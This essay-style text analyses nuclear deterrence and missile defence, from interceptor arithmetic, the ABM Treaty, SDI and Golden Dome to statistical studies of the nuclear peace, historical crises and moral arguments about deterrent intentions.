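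A country can defend its cities against missiles much more easily if it has already destroyed most of the enemy's weapons. Suppose it fires two interceptors at each incoming warhead, and each interceptor has a 60 per cent chance of hitting. Each warhead then has a 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, chance of getting past both.

If the enemy fires 500 warheads at a country with a missile shield, 80 arrive and the country is ruined. If the country strikes first and leaves the enemy only 30 warheads, about five arrive, instead of the 30 it would have to expect without the shield. Five nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe, but a desperate enough government might think its country could survive them.

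Engaging all 500 warheads takes 1,000 interceptors. The table adds a country that can afford only 60, enough for 30 warheads.

| Interceptors | Warheads that arrive if the enemy strikes first | Warheads that arrive if the country strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 30 |
| 60 | about 475 | about 5 |
| 1,000 | 80 | about 5 |

The small shield is almost useless against a full attack, but it works as well as the large one against a weakened retaliation. In the earlier model of crisis stability, a country does better to strike first once the chance of being attacked exceeds F/S, where F is its expected loss if it strikes first and S is its expected loss if the enemy does. If damage rises in proportion to the number of warheads that arrive, this threshold is 6 per cent without a shield and 1 per cent with 60 interceptors. With 1,000 interceptors it returns to 6 per cent, because the shield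 stops the same share of either attack. The large shield is dangerous mainly because it cuts retaliation to a level that some government might accept.

The enemy can also calculate that, to land 30 warheads after a first strike, it would now need about 188 to survive instead of 30. It could build more missiles, hide them better or launch them at the first warning. Crisis Magazine's *The New Nuclear Debates* (1984) describes the fear that an opponent will use a sword from behind a shield. In a crisis, that fear would give the enemy a reason to attack both the other side's defences and its missiles.

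The illustration favours the defence because it assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. If whatever makes the first interceptor miss a warhead also makes the second miss, the second adds nothing, and 200 of the 500 warheads get through. Decoys could let even more through. If each warhead travels with nine convincing decoys, the interceptors face 5,000 objects. A thousand interceptors, each fired at a different object, would stop only about 60 of the 500 warheads.

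### Guarding silos

Interceptors that protect missiles have nearly the opposite effect on stability from those that protect cities. In the earlier example, an attacker who fired one accurate warhead at each of 400 silos left about 25 intact. If each silo had one interceptor with a 60 per cent chance of success, about 250 would survive. The same 400 interceptors placed around cities would let through 160 of 400 warheads.

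A silo defence can therefore fail quite often and still preserve the defender's ability to retaliate. The attacker's people remain as exposed as before, so the attacker gains less by striking first, and the defender has less reason to launch its missiles in a hurry.

In 1969 the United States tried to change the purpose of its missile defence from protecting the population to protecting its own missiles. McNamara had planned Sentinel, a thin defence of the whole country against a small Chinese attack or an unauthorised launch. Its interceptors would have carried hydrogen bombs, and people who lived near the proposed sites didn't want them. President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which was supposed to protect Minuteman silos using largely the same equipment.

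Panofsky heard about the change from David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, while they waited for a delayed flight in San Francisco. As he recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he approved of the purpose but told Packard that the hardware was wrong for it. Packard later told a Senate committee that he had consulted Panofsky, who happened to be in the audience, and the senators asked Panofsky to testify.

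He told them that Safeguard had too few interceptors and that one of its main radars was far easier to destroy than the silos it guarded. Blast pressure of 25 pounds per square inch would disable the radar, while a silo could withstand about 1,000. He calculated that, at the rate the Soviet Union was adding missiles, Safeguard would delay Minuteman's vulnerability by three weeks.

### The ABM Treaty

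The Soviet Union had built a defence around Leningrad, dismantled it because it didn't work, and then started another around Moscow. American engineers couldn't know how large it would become, so they looked for ways through it. Light decoys follow the same path as a warhead in space but slow down in the atmosphere, where radar can tell them apart. Heavier decoys work better, and Panofsky recalled that engineers realised a decoy heavy enough to pass for a warhead might as well contain a bomb.

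The missile defence around Moscow helped lead to the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile send warheads to several targets. The defence never grew beyond 64 interceptors, but by the time this was clear, the American military had found other uses for MIRVs, including attacks on silos. MIRVs came to threaten both countries' land-based missiles.

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two defended sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Nixon had accepted the argument that additional missiles could quickly overwhelm any defence then available. In 1974 the two countries reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence around Moscow, while the United States closed its Safeguard system in 1976 after a few months of operation.

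The treaty assured each government that its existing missiles would get through, and in Panofsky's view this removed the need to build more. He credited it with levelling off the number of missiles and bombers. But both countries still had other reasons to build weapons. They kept adding warheads to their missiles, and the number of warheads worldwide rose until 1986. The treaty also made mutual vulnerability a legal obligation, which gave Brennan stronger grounds than in 1969 for calling it a policy.

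### Reagan's initiative and Nitze's test

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that critics called Star Wars because much of it involved weapons in space. The astronomer Robert Jastrow argued that the United States could already defend important military sites, and that defending cities was only a matter of engineering and money. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaigning group, replied that the curvature of the earth and the properties of lasers made a nearly perfect shield very unlikely.

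Reagan suggested several times that the United States might share its defences with the Soviet Union. The historian Michael Howard went further and proposed that the two countries develop them together. According to Crisis Magazine, he thought even a Soviet refusal would be a propaganda victory for the West.

Sharing would prevent either country from having a shield when the other had none. It would not by itself make a crisis safer, because in the earlier example each country would then expect five warheads in retaliation for a first strike instead of 30. But if each had only 30 warheads, all well hidden, about five would get through no matter who fired first. This is the best version of the escape that Brennan wanted, but it requires enormous cuts in both arsenals first, and each government would have to trust the other not to hide any missiles.

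Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, set three conditions for deployment in 1985. A defence had to work, it had to survive a direct attack, and adding to it had to cost less than the additional weapons needed to overcome it. If stopping one more warhead takes n interceptors at price a, and the enemy pays w for that warhead, then the third condition is

na < w.

If the defence fires two interceptors at each warhead, an interceptor has to cost less than half as much as a warhead for defence to be cheaper than attack. If the enemy adds nine cheap decoys to each warhead and the defence cannot tell them apart from it, an interceptor has to cost less than about a twentieth as much as a warhead.

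No SDI system met these conditions, and the United States deployed none of its space weapons. By the end of the decade, analysts were also considering more limited goals. The Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Defenses* (1989) compared the administration's plan with programmes to defend against accidental launches, protect missile silos, or prepare for a Soviet breakthrough.

### The withdrawal from the treaty and the test record

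In May 2001 President George W. Bush said that security should rest on more than the "grim premise" that each side could destroy the other. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying that it urgently needed a defence against missiles that North Korea, Iran and Iraq might acquire. It exempted the system from the usual rule that the Pentagon must test a weapon before buying it, and put most of the interceptors in their silos before their design had passed an intercept test.

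There are now 44 of these interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Each releases a device that steers itself into a warhead in space. The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) reports that the interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. The tests were easy. Only two used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile, and the decoys were deliberately much brighter or dimmer than the warhead. In every successful test, the organisers chose a time when the sun would light the target against a dark background.

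Operators would probably fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of success and failed independently, four would stop a warhead 96 per cent of the time. Firing four at each of ten warheads would use 40 of the 44 interceptors and leave about a one-in-three chance that at least one warhead got through. If North Korea surrounded a warhead with identical balloons, the system would run out of interceptors after about ten objects. At roughly $70 million per interceptor, firing at each balloon would cost at least $280 million.

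Other missile defences have done better, but against easier targets. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, the defenders probably stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the medium-range ballistic missiles that didn't fail on their own. This was a success because the missiles carried ordinary explosives and hit air bases, but the same interception rate against nuclear warheads aimed at cities would have been a disaster.

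### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a far larger defence on 27 January 2025, and soon named it Golden Dome. His order called for protection against missile attacks by Russia, China and weaker countries. It also called for interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles in the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, before the missiles can release warheads and decoys.

A satellite in low orbit circles the earth and can't stay above North Korea, so a constellation needs hundreds of interceptors for every one that is close enough to engage a missile as it rises. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) therefore allowed for 7,800 interceptors to engage ten missiles launched together. Each satellite would cost about $22 million and last five years, according to details quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core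 Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, so the United States would need about 30,000 over two decades.

The physicists calculated that about 4,000 orbiting interceptors could in principle defend against ten of North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 missiles, but that ten solid-fuelled Hwasong-18s, which burn for a much shorter time, would require about 16,000. They assumed that the interceptors would fire almost automatically, leaving no time for anyone to check whether the alarm was real. Sensors would need about 45 seconds to work out a Hwasong-18's course, and an interceptor would have to hit it within the next 100 seconds or so to protect the whole continental United States.

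Cheaper rockets have revived the idea of orbiting interceptors. The United States gave up an earlier plan for them, Brilliant Pebbles, at a time when launching so many satellites would have been extremely difficult. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) points out that Starlink, a commercial network, now has more than 10,000 satellites. But launches make up less than 5 per cent of the budget office's cost estimate for the orbital layer, so even cheaper launches would barely reduce the total.

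The plan does very badly on Nitze's third condition. If 7,800 interceptors can engage ten missiles, engaging an eleventh launched at the same time from the same region would take about 780 more interceptors, which would cost $17 billion before any replacements. Pimpale expects AI to cut hardware costs tenfold, but the extra interceptors would still cost $1.7 billion, far more than a missile.

Estimates of Golden Dome's total cost differ widely. Trump said in May 2025 that the system would cost $175 billion and take three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, has since put the cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion, but over 20 years and for a design it devised itself, because the Pentagon has not published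 its own. Guetlein may be planning a much smaller system than the executive order described.

Golden Dome's first stage is due by 2028 and relies mostly on equipment the Pentagon already owns. It should deter an attack by a "rogue nation" or a "coercive decapitation" strike, which is aimed at the country's leaders. New technology would follow by 2035, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. Protecting leaders so that they can still order retaliation resembles guarding silos more than guarding cities, and could make a surprise attack less tempting. Officials still promise more, and Edwards (2026), in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*, quotes Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, on building an "impenetrable shield". The budget office said that even the much more expensive system it had assessed would not be impenetrable.

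Guetlein says two tests have shown the sensors, communications and weapons working together, according to *Golden Dome Missile Shield Passes First Tests, Targets 2028 Launch*, an article by AMAC, an advocacy group that supports the project. The Pentagon has kept the details secret, so outsiders cannot judge how realistic the tests were. The Space Force has given 12 companies $3.2 billion to develop orbital interceptors. It plans to begin flight tests in 2027 and try to destroy a missile in flight in 2029, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*.

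Funding may be a more immediate problem for Golden Dome than physics. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Republican-led Senate committee cut the administration's $17 billion request in a draft spending bill. The administration wanted most of the money to come through a separate budget bill that can pass without Democratic votes, and the committee said relying on that bill threatened the programme. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported the same day that the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, denied that temporary funding was slowing the work.

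### Russian and Chinese responses

Russia and China jointly condemned the plan in May 2025 as deeply destabilising. Russia had been preparing for American missile defences long before that. President Putin has announced a large missile called Sarmat that can carry many warheads and decoys, gliding warheads that manoeuvre in flight, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Interceptors that hit warheads in space would be no use against the last two.

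China has developed decoys, jammers and manoeuvring warheads, and in 2021 it reportedly tested a glider that travelled part of the way in orbit. The Pentagon says China justifies this work as necessary to get past missile defences. The American Physical Society makes a similar argument about China's new silos. The US Navy planned to have 60 ships able to carry a faster interceptor, which hit an intercontinental-range target in a 2020 test under favourable conditions. Together with those in Alaska and California, these interceptors could greatly outnumber the Chinese missiles left after an American first strike. This is the 60-interceptor case in the illustration, and it could worry Chinese planners even if they doubted that the interceptors worked well.

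None of these weapons can be a reaction to Golden Dome, because they came before it. China began rapidly expanding its arsenal only about two decades after the United States left the ABM Treaty. That could be a slow response to American interceptors, but China had also become much richer and may have wanted a larger arsenal anyway. The physicists make a stronger general point, which is that weapons take a decade or more to develop, so planners have to prepare for the shield an enemy may have in 20 years. Rivals therefore react to a shield from the start, although it offers decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect.

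### The case for a shield

Defenders of missile defence reply that it can be worth having even if it can't stop a full Russian attack, because it might stop a missile launched by accident, which deterrence can't prevent. A one-megaton warhead launched by mistake would kill about 470,000 people if it hit Detroit. Two interceptors, each with the illustrative 60 per cent success rate, would reduce the expected toll to about 75,000. A Russian missile would still carry any decoys fitted to it, so the real benefit might be much smaller, but it would hardly be zero.

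A limited shield could also make blackmail harder. If North Korea threatened to destroy Honolulu to stop the United States from defending South Korea, one missile might be enough to make the threat convincing without a shield. With the same two interceptors for each missile, a single missile would have an 84 per cent chance of failing, and North Korea would face retaliation whether or not it got through. If North Korea fired ten, there would be about an 83 per cent chance of at least one getting through, but a threat to start a large nuclear war is less believable than a threat to fire a single missile. An American president might therefore be less likely to abandon an ally out of fear, but might also take more risks than the shield justified.

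The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), the American institute that also favours counterforce, wants a stronger national missile defence against China as well. It rejects the view that deliberately keeping Americans vulnerable to China or Russia preserves stability. It argues that a president who had left the country undefended for that reason would struggle to justify the decision to the survivors of even a small attack.

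When asked whether Golden Dome might be destabilising, General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, said the government was responsible for protecting its citizens from new threats. Crisis Magazine complained in 1984 that the scientists who opposed missile defence rarely discussed the morality of refusing to defend innocent people. The complaint is fair, since a government that could save a million people would need a very good reason not to. Whether a shield protects people depends on how the enemy responds. If 60 interceptors led a rival to add 200 warheads, Americans would be safer from an accidental launch or a small attack but in more danger from a large one.

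## What the record shows about mutual vulnerability and peace

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945. Supporters of deterrence usually credit mutual vulnerability. But the record would look the same if no government had wanted to attack, or if a few officers had guessed right during false alarms. Nuclear powers have also not used these weapons against countries that had no way to retaliate, which mutual vulnerability does not explain.

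### Four explanations

Mutual vulnerability explains the caution between the superpowers fairly well. American and Soviet leaders quarrelled over Berlin, Korea and Cuba without starting a general war. Mutual vulnerability explains less well why the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons. Neither opponent had any, although the Americans had to consider how the Soviet Union might respond.

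The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this restraint largely to a taboo. In her view, officials came to think of nuclear weapons as something a decent government doesn't use, even when using them would be safe. The taboo probably took time to develop, since in 1955 President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons as one would use a bullet.

The political scientist John Mueller doubts that nuclear weapons were needed to keep the peace. He argues that the winners of the Second World War were broadly satisfied with the postwar borders and remembered how destructive conventional war had been. His argument fits Europe much better than South Asia, where India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir and have repeatedly fought over it.

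The remaining explanation is luck, and it is compatible with all the others. Fear of retaliation could have prevented most wars and still left a few occasions when peace depended on chance.

### Counting wars between nuclear states

*Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence* (Steward, 2017) calculated that nuclear powers made up an average of 3.75 per cent of the world's countries after 1946 but took part in 19.8 per cent of wars. They fought on opposite sides in only one of those wars, at Kargil in 1999.

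Peace between nuclear powers is weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks, because there are so few pairs of them. Nine countries make 36 pairs, while the 193 members of the United Nations make more than 18,000. Suppose any two countries had one chance in 5,000 of going to war in a given year, and nuclear weapons made no difference. The chance of no war among 36 pairs in 50 years would still be about 70 per cent.

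In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) tried to measure the effect of nuclear weapons on war by comparing pairs of countries year by year. He found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both countries had nuclear weapons, but war was more likely when only one did. He also found support for the stability-instability paradox, the idea that safety from nuclear war encourages smaller conflicts. According to Steward, Rauchhaus's 95 per cent confidence interval implied that pairs without nuclear weapons were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times more likely to go to war than pairs in which both countries had them.

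Rauchhaus's estimate of how much nuclear weapons reduce the risk of war between two countries that both have them is not credible. The data contained no war between two nuclear powers, and a standard regression can't handle a category in which the event never happens, because a larger effect always fits the data slightly better.

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) repeated the analysis with a method designed for this problem. They found that pairs of nuclear powers were not significantly less likely to go to war than pairs without nuclear weapons. Pairs of nuclear powers were also no more likely to fight at lower levels, once the analysis accounted for how often they had fought before acquiring the weapons. In an earlier article about the work, Bell and Miller (2013) pointed out that most nuclear powers are far apart and that a conventional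 war between great powers would be extremely expensive even without nuclear weapons.

Bell and Miller have so few cases that their data are compatible with nuclear weapons having a strong effect or none. They allow that the weapons may deter certain wars, such as wars of conquest.

They did find more low-level conflict when only one country had nuclear weapons, apparently because nuclear powers expand their interests and start disputes with new opponents. But *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, a reanalysis of their data, found that this result depended heavily on including every pair of countries and treating them as comparable.

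Studies that count only direct fighting may also miss wars that nuclear powers fight through others. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflicts to the data and found that pairs of nuclear powers were significantly more likely to engage in them. This finding supports the paradox better than Rauchhaus's result does, though two superpowers with allies all over the world might have fought through them even without nuclear weapons.

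### Whether larger arsenals win crises

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examined 26 confrontations between pairs of nuclear powers from 1946 to 2001 and found that the country with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. If mutual vulnerability made extra warheads useless, a larger arsenal should have given no advantage in a crisis. Kroenig thought the country with more warheads could accept a greater risk of war.

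Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, checked Kroenig's calculations. Researchers often accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. His figure was 0.3 per cent. Correcting an error in how the data grouped the two sides of each confrontation raised it to 3.9 per cent, and a further correction for the small number of cases raised it to 7.2 per cent.

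Higgins and colleagues also questioned some of Kroenig's cases. He had included France in the Berlin crisis of 1961 while listing its arsenal as zero, and Israel in the war of June 1967, although the head of the CIA had said in May that there were no nuclear weapons in the area. The countries that won consistently were those with an assured second-strike capability, as Schelling would have expected, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

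Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 threats from between 1918 and 2001 that were meant to change another country's behaviour. They found that nuclear powers were no more likely than other countries to succeed.

In an online debate, Kroenig (2013) replied that hardly anything in their data predicted success, and that in 10 of 29 statistical models nuclear weapons made a threat less likely to work. He took this as a sign that the data were faulty. A reader suggested that weak countries might do well because they avoid crises they expect to lose. Kroenig answered that the study's online appendix ruled this out, but the blog editor who organised the debate could find nothing about it there.

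The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a government can win a crisis by keeping what it already has, while Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at demands for change. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues more broadly that crises work in different ways, so studies' results depend on which cases they include.

### Cuba, October 1962

Individual crises give better evidence of what leaders feared. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy's military advisers wanted to bomb the sites and invade, but he chose a naval blockade, partly because the air force couldn't promise to destroy every missile. The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but a single surviving missile could have destroyed an American city.

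Khrushchev had even more to fear than Kennedy. He withdrew the Soviet missiles from Cuba in return for a public American promise not to invade the island and a secret one to remove Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Mutual vulnerability very probably restrained both men, even though their arsenals were very unequal.

Mutual vulnerability didn't prevent the Cuban missile crisis, and Soviet nuclear weakness probably helped cause it. Steward calls Khrushchev's decision to send the missiles reckless because the Soviet Union could already retaliate against an American attack. But the Soviet long-range force was small and exposed, and putting missiles in Cuba was a quick way to strengthen it.

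The worst dangers came from people neither leader fully controlled. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the captain had lost contact with Moscow, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. The officer said that a colleague, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm the captain. Others have disputed parts of this story.

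A captain who believes that war has already started can't save his country's cities by holding back, so the threat to them gives him little reason to wait. The torpedo also couldn't deter the American crews, because they didn't know it was there. Mutual vulnerability made both leaders careful, but it also meant that a mistake by someone far below them could have killed millions.

### The false alarm of September 1983

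On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rejected a false warning of an American attack. Satellites had indicated one missile launch and then four more. Relations with the United States were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board.

Petrov's job was to advise his superiors, not to launch missile strikes himself. They would have had only minutes to decide, and he told them that the system was malfunctioning. He later explained that he distrusted the new system, that ground radar showed nothing and that he believed nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines.

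Nobody in Washington was planning an attack that night, so there was nothing to deter. The danger came from the preparations for retaliation. But Petrov's reasoning made sense only because the Soviet Union could retaliate. Five missiles would have left most Soviet forces intact, so firing them would have been suicidal for an American president.

That argument would not have helped Petrov if the computer had reported 500 missiles. It's also uncertain what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack. His superiors might have waited for the radar, especially since Soviet submarines at sea could have retaliated later.

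### Kargil and May 2025

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year Pakistani soldiers, many of them disguised as local militants, had occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India recaptured most of the positions, and Pakistan withdrew the rest of its men under American pressure. Roughly a thousand soldiers died, perhaps more.

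The scholars S. Paul Kapur and Sumit Ganguly disagree about whether nuclear weapons caused the war. Kapur thinks they encouraged Pakistan, because India would hesitate to respond with its larger army. Ganguly points to older motives and argues that the weapons helped keep the fighting small. Pakistani officers had reportedly proposed similar operations before the tests, but earlier leaders had rejected them. This suggests that the weapons made the plan more attractive, but it could also mean that the leaders of 1999 had worse judgement.

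India's conduct is easier to interpret. It ordered its air force not to cross the dividing line, even though attacking Pakistani supply bases would have saved Indian lives. It probably did so partly because it feared nuclear war and partly because it hoped to keep foreign support.

Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, uses a model to argue that conventional war becomes much less likely when at least one country has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. The Kargil war seems to fit this model poorly, because India and Pakistan fought even though their arsenals were so tiny and new that neither country could have been very sure its weapons would survive an attack.

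In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites it described as militant camps, some of them in Pakistan's Punjab province, far outside the disputed territory. Four days of air combat and missile and drone attacks followed. India also struck several Pakistani air bases, including one close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

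In 1999 Pakistan gambled that India would limit its response, and in 2025 India gambled that it could bomb Pakistan without provoking a nuclear response. Both were right about that. But in 2025 India went well beyond the limits it had kept to in 1999, and a government that gets away with each attack may go further in the next until it misjudges what the other will accept.

The two cases support part of the paradox. Nuclear weapons clearly don't prevent small wars, and each government seems to have counted on the other's fear of a large one. It's less clear that the weapons make small wars more frequent, because India and Pakistan had already fought in 1947, 1965 and 1971. Neither later conflict was nearly as serious as the 1971 war, in which Pakistan lost half its population when Bangladesh became independent.

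### Whether the superpowers accepted stalemate

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that secure second-strike forces had revolutionized international politics. Since neither superpower could win a nuclear war, neither could gain much by threatening one. According to *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (d'Ambruoso, 2021), Jervis expected the status quo to last, crises to be rare, and gaining or losing an ally to matter less.

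Brendan Green argued in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that the superpowers never behaved as if they had accepted a stalemate. Even after the ABM Treaty, the United States made its missiles more accurate and kept looking for ways to track Soviet submarines. Green thinks American leaders doubted that mutual vulnerability would last and wanted an advantage if it didn't. They were willing to limit the number of weapons partly because they expected to do better in a competition over quality.

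According to *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, Green, Lieber and Press all argue that countries constantly try to make their rivals' nuclear forces less survivable. Competition in conventional weapons continued too, and *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* notes that NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent enormous sums every year preparing for an invasion that nuclear weapons were supposed to make pointless.

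Jervis's followers can reply that leaders often misunderstand their own situation. In the 1980s Jervis called American nuclear strategy illogical, so he hardly expected governments to follow his advice. On this view the arms race was an expensive mistake, but it matters more that it never made either superpower confident enough to attack.

The reply is partly convincing, but it makes the theory hard to test. If restraint counts as evidence for the theory and an arms race counts only as an error, almost any policy is compatible with it. Green is probably right that governments didn't trust the stalemate, as Soviet officials confirmed in interviews after the Cold War, but Jervis's school better explains why neither superpower tried to use its advantages in a war.

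### A small risk over many years

None of this establishes how likely nuclear war has been. If the chance is r each year, the chance of at least one war in n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Even if the risk of nuclear war had been as high as 1 per cent a year, there would have been about a 45 per cent chance of getting from 1945 to the present without one. Steward likewise concludes that the record is consistent with an average of one nuclear war between rivals per century.

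The record is better evidence against very high risks of war than against lower ones. If the risk were 3.7 per cent a year, the chance of 80 years without a war would be only about 5 per cent. But the record barely distinguishes a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. Eighty peaceful years are only about twice as likely at the lower risk, even though the higher one exposes civilians to ten times the danger each year.

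The actual risk also changes from year to year. It was surely much higher in October 1962 than in most of the 1990s, and a long-term average is a poor guide to the next crisis. The political scientist Andrew Bennett doubts that research will produce a clear estimate of the risk. He compares nuclear use to plane crashes and reactor accidents, which are also rare, and thinks it is more useful to study the paths that could lead to nuclear use. Petrov's false alarm, for example, is a good reason to check satellite warnings against radar, whatever the yearly risk may be.

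## Moral and legal objections to threatening civilians

Threatening to destroy cities may be wrong even if it has helped to prevent a war. Most people would say that a man who plans to murder his neighbour's children if the neighbour attacks him is already doing something wrong. Many philosophers and theologians have objected on the same grounds to governments that plan to answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker's cities.

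### The argument from wrongful intentions

The best-known version of the objection has three premises:

1. It is wrong to kill civilians deliberately.
2. If it would be wrong to do something, it is also wrong to intend to do it, even on a condition that may never arise.
3. Nuclear deterrence depends on an intention to kill civilians if the enemy attacks.

If all three are true, nuclear deterrence is wrong even when it succeeds and nobody fires a weapon. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, calls this probably the most widely accepted moral objection to deterrence. He opposes deterrence but thinks this argument is bad.

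The ban on deliberately killing civilians comes from the just war tradition, Christian and later secular thinking about when and how people may fight. Its rule of discrimination forbids intentional attacks on noncombatants, and its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose harm outweighs the good they are likely to achieve. A strike on an isolated missile base might satisfy both rules, but destroying Leningrad to punish the Soviet government would break the rule of discrimination.

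Few people have openly rejected this ban. Graham Leonard, the bishop of London, apparently did in 1982, when he suggested that using nuclear weapons might be "morally acceptable" in a fallen world. By contrast, the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) that a country that waged such a war would lose its claim to have values worth fighting for, and that its institutions would deserve no more loyalty than Hitler's.

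### Kavka's paradoxes

The claim that it is wrong to intend a wrongful act seems almost too obvious to need an argument. If a man sets out to murder someone and the victim dies of a heart attack first, the man seems as bad as a murderer. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, adds that attaching a condition to the intention usually makes little difference. Someone who decides to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again deserves no credit if the neighbour never does.

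Kavka thought nuclear deterrence might be an exception to the principle that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. He imagined a country whose only likely way to prevent a terrible and unjust attack is to really intend to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and retaliation would do roughly as much harm as the attack, or less. If the attack came anyway, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka argued that it should still form the intention, because doing so would probably save millions of lives at a small risk of carrying it out.

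Intentions normally matter because of the actions they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects what the enemy does, and if it works, there is never occasion to act on it. An angry person who intends to kill a neighbour wants to do so, whereas a government may intend to retaliate while desperately hoping not to.

Kavka argued that a good and rational leader could not form the intention to retaliate against civilians, because she would know that she should not carry it out. He later illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle in which a billionaire offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight, the man intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make him ill for a day. The man will be paid before the time comes to drink, and he will then have no reason to drink the toxin. Because he knows this, he seems unable to form the intention, however much he wants the money.

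A good leader in Kavka's situation would therefore have to make herself worse, perhaps by training herself to care more about revenge than about innocent lives. She could also hand the decision to someone more vengeful or to a machine. Kavka thought we would most admire a leader who sincerely tried to corrupt herself and failed.

The philosopher David Gauthier went further than Kavka, arguing that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent intention, it is rational to carry it out. Kavka's view, which defends the intention but not carrying it out, is more plausible, since once deterrence has failed, retaliation would only kill more people. But Kavka's defence of the intention depends on the risk of having to carry it out being small, and a risk of 0.5 per cent a year would add up to about 22 per cent over 50 years.

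McMahan disputed the claim about intentions with an example of two undemocratic countries. The leaders of Sinceria fully intend to retaliate if an enemy attacks. The leaders of Incertia have read the moral argument and deliberately avoid deciding. Their enemy senses their doubt and is more likely to attack, and if it does, they might panic and retaliate after all.

Suppose Sinceria has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 4 per cent chance of being attacked and a 50 per cent chance of retaliating if it is. Incertia is then twice as likely to destroy a foreign city. Yet under the argument from intentions, only Sinceria is in the wrong, which McMahan considers absurd.

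He also asked how strict the ban on wrongful intentions is. If it is absolute, successfully deterring a war is as wrong as burning down cities. If it is not, the benefits of deterrence might outweigh the wrong. McMahan preferred to say that it is normally wrong to risk committing a terrible crime, or to support a policy that risks it in one's name. This principle condemns Incertia as well as Sinceria, but it doesn't settle whether deterrence is wrong, because a large enough benefit could justify a small enough risk.

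### Bluffs, and deaths that nobody intends

A government could try to bluff by threatening retaliation without intending to carry it out. A president might secretly decide never to retaliate, and the enemy might still hold back because it could not be sure of that decision.

McMahan replied that a president cannot bluff alone. The crews who would fire the missiles must be ready to obey, and the armed forces select and train them to be. If the crews were all bluffing, the enemy would probably find out. A British prime minister could privately order no retaliation in the letters that the country's missile submarines carry, but the crews don't know what the letters say, so they must still be prepared to fire.

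Walzer (1977) argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that automating retaliation would not remove moral responsibility for it. Even if a machine launched the weapons after an attack and nobody decided to retaliate at the time, the people who designed and ordered the machine would be responsible, because they would have intended the retaliation when they set it up.

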